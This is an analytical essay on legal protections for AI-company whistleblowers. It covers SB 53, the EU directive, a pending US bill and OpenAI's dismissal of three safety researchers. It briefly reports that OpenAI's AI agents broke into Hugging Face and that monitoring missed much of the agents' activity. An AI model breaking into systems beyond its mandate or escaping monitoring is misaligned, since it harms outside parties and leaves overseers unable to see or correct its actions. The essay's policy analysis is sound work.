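Google's general code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind's staff, directs employees to raise concerns with a manager, human resources or an ethics helpline, and forbids retaliation. Under DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, internal councils decide whether a risky model is safe enough to release. The framework doesn't set up a separate route for employees who think a council made the wrong decision.

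A California law, SB 53, has set a minimum for all three companies since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to let certain employees report serious dangers anonymously. According to the National Law Review, the company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and give its officers and directors quarterly summaries of reports and responses.

Directors should now hear about these concerns, but possibly too late. If an employee files a report just after a quarterly summary, about 13 weeks may pass before the next one. A model due for release in two weeks would by then have been on sale for 11 weeks. A company can tell its directors sooner, but the law doesn't require it to delay the release or publish the disagreement. In both respects the channels at AI companies are weaker than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's non-concurrence process, in which the agency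 normally answers the objection before deciding and the objector can ask for publication.

### Who California's law protects

SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it bars contracts that would stop them from making a protected report. The law may not protect contractors, or engineers who train models and happen to notice a danger. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted.

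Protected employees can report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a *catastrophic risk*. The Act defines that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from a source listed in the Act, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

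That threshold is very high for a whistleblower law. Suppose a tester has good reason to think a model will help people carry out attacks that each injure 20 people. She can report a violation of some other law under California's general whistleblower statute, but if the release is legal, neither law clearly protects her. Asking employees to estimate the size of a disaster before reporting it also repeats the problem Thiokol's engineers had the night before Challenger's launch, when they could see a danger but couldn't quantify it.

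The remedies are moderate. An employee can ask a court to order the company to stop retaliating, and can recover legal fees after winning. The rule on proof helps employees more, because once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### Europe's rules and the American bill

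Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and several other groups. An employer that dismisses a whistleblower has to show that the dismissal had nothing to do with the report. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. If the authorities haven't acted within about three months, or the danger to the public is imminent, a whistleblower can go public and remain protected. This last provision comes closest to the fourth request in the "Right to Warn" letter.

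The directive protects only reports of lawbreaking, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as loss of control. An employee who thinks a company is ignoring one of these risks can therefore usually point to a possible breach. Signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks, even if the company has not broken a rule.

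It is unclear how much this helps someone employed in San Francisco under an American contract. Google DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU, but since 1999 British law has protected workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger is legal.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Its backers include senators as far apart politically as Josh Hawley and Brian Schatz, according to the Office of Senator Coons (2025). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley also tried to fast-track the original bill in late September, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

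| | Who is protected | Which dangers | Who can receive the report | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who work on serious safety risks | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the Act | State attorney general, federal authorities, people in the company | Court order and legal fees |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities, sometimes the public | Varies by country |
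| US bill (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security flaws, violations of federal law, and failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Congress, the Justice Department, the company | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

The bill would also stop companies from making employees sign these rights away or take disputes to private arbitration. Unlike the SEC's programme for financial whistleblowers, it offers no reward. Rewards may matter less here than in finance, where they encouraged people to report frauds when they otherwise had little to gain from doing so. Many AI researchers who object already seem strongly motivated, and their main worry is losing their job or equity.

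Bills that Congress hasn't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won control of both houses in November, and a bill with sponsors from both parties has a reasonable chance of being reintroduced. Other federal AI bills could override state laws like SB 53. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, who is rewriting one of the main bills, wants it to override only state laws that are less strict than the bill itself.

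### Dangers that break no law

Protecting only reports of lawbreaking works well for accounting fraud, which legislators had already defined as an offence, but badly for AI, whose worst risks no legislation addresses. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in would have struggled to cite a law against it. Sayidali and colleagues argue that current federal law might not have clearly protected someone who took such a warning to the government.

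The obvious fix is to protect reports of danger as well as reports of crime. Federal law has done this for government employees for decades, using the same phrase as Grassley's bill, "substantial and specific danger". In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads in the capital safe. No law set how many officers she needed. The government dismissed her, and she got her job back in 2011 after years in the courts. To decide whether the danger she described was substantial and specific, the judges considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be.

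An AI researcher could usually answer the last question more convincingly than the first. If she thinks a model has a 2% chance of helping someone start an epidemic, a court might find the danger too speculative to count as "substantial", even though the possible harm is enormous. A warning backed by test results, like the one about the monitoring gap at OpenAI, would have a much better chance than a general warning that companies are racing too fast. Courts tend to treat a general warning as a policy disagreement, which the law for government employees doesn't protect by itself.

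The bill requires a reasonable belief, and it protects reports to people who can investigate, not posts on social media. These limits address a reasonable worry about the broader standard, which is that anyone can call a product dangerous and a company shouldn't have to keep every employee who does. A mistaken report to a congressional committee or the Justice Department does limited harm, while an employee who stays quiet because no statute covers the concern may be the only person who knows about the problem.

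### The dismissals of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company had let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Korbak was the groups' main technical contact at OpenAI. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was representing OpenAI in an effort by several companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable to the people who monitor them. Wang had coined "pacing", the term the July employee letter made famous.

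The researchers gave their side on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, but he said nobody told him which messages were at fault or put anything in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

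Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leaders, the researchers added that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access for her work and couldn't get the IT staff to remove it afterwards.

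OpenAI told AFP on 1 October that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*). It later told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). On 7 October, a research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. On 9 October, the day after the researchers published their letter, the company said on X that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

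Both sides agree that OpenAI gave the handling of information as its reason for the firings, and that the company had invited METR in. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its researchers talk freely with others in the field. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, noted that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from the statement.

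OpenAI hasn't published its investigation or said which of the three did what, and no outside body is known to have reviewed the evidence. The two accounts could both be partly true, since a company may discover a real breach only because it was looking for a reason to dismiss someone.

There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI did not simply purge its critics. By the researchers' own count, nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter, and most evidently kept their jobs. If a company dismisses 3% of its staff in an ordinary year, about 12 of those 400 would be dismissed regardless of what they had signed. Korbak had also posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so. But it is harder to attribute to chance that three people so central to the same safety projects left in one week. A single inquiry into contacts with METR could explain two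 of the dismissals, but it doesn't obviously explain Wang's.

Two dismissals at OpenAI also count against it. In each case the employee had raised an objection, and the company gave another reason for the dismissal that outsiders couldn't check. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher dismissed in 2024, said he had received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak protection against espionage, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI said his security concerns hadn't led to his dismissal. In January 2026 it dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she denied.

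SB 53 might only partly help the three researchers. They worked on safety, so they plausibly count as covered employees, and Korbak's internal warnings about monitoring could qualify as protected reports if he reasonably feared a catastrophe. His messages to METR probably wouldn't qualify under SB 53 or the federal bill, because neither lists outside evaluators as recipients. OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers over information leaving the company, the part of their conduct that these laws protect least.

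### Evaluators as a way out for concerns

An outside evaluator can help a worried employee in ways a journalist or a senator can't. It has the expertise to tell a serious flaw from a minor one, and it can check the employee's claim if it has access to company records. The employee doesn't have to go public, and the evaluator can raise the problem as its own finding so managers needn't learn who noticed it first. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood's report gave the public a much better idea of the attack's scale.

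Access has grown quickly since Amodei and Altman made their pledges in September, but Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay without making similar commitments, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The same month, California passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

Evaluators still work largely on the companies' terms. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication. A company can also end the arrangement, which gives an evaluator a reason to be tactful. METR declined to comment on the October dismissals, perhaps out of prudence, and an employee in trouble can't count on an evaluator for public support. Arthur Andersen depended on Enron's fees and removed Carl Bass when Enron complained. An evaluator that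 depends on a company for access is under similar pressure, even if it takes no money.

The dismissals weaken the arrangement even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An embedded evaluator learns a lot from casual conversations with staff about which tests to distrust and which logs to ask for. Employees who aren't sure what they may say will probably only answer direct questions, so the evaluator would need to know already what to ask.

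### What companies may reasonably keep secret

AI companies have information they need to protect. If someone steals a model's *weights*, the numbers that encode what it has learned, they can run it without any of the developer's safeguards. Details of an unfixed security flaw help attackers, and results from tests on biological weapons might help a terrorist. Companies also hold millions of users' private conversations. Safety dissenters often agree that this information needs protection. Aschenbrenner's memo asked for more secrecy, and the "Right to Warn" letter accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

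Contacts between rival companies also carry a legal risk. Lau and colleagues report that after the September pledges, four AI chatbot subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking competition law by agreeing to slow down. Lawyers at these companies might now be nervous about researchers discussing safety plans with counterparts at rival companies, as Balesni's job required.

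None of this justifies keeping the safety problem secret. An employee can tell an evaluator that the monitoring system misses a third of the agents' activity without sharing the system's code. But if the company alone decides what counts as sensitive, and does so after the conversation, it can treat an embarrassing test result as a trade secret.

The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. A useful rule would name the approved evaluators, list the few kinds of information that need clearance, and treat a request as approved if nobody answers it within a few days. It would also require the company to give written reasons when it accuses someone of a breach. With such a rule, either OpenAI or Korbak could have shown whether he had broken a specific clause.
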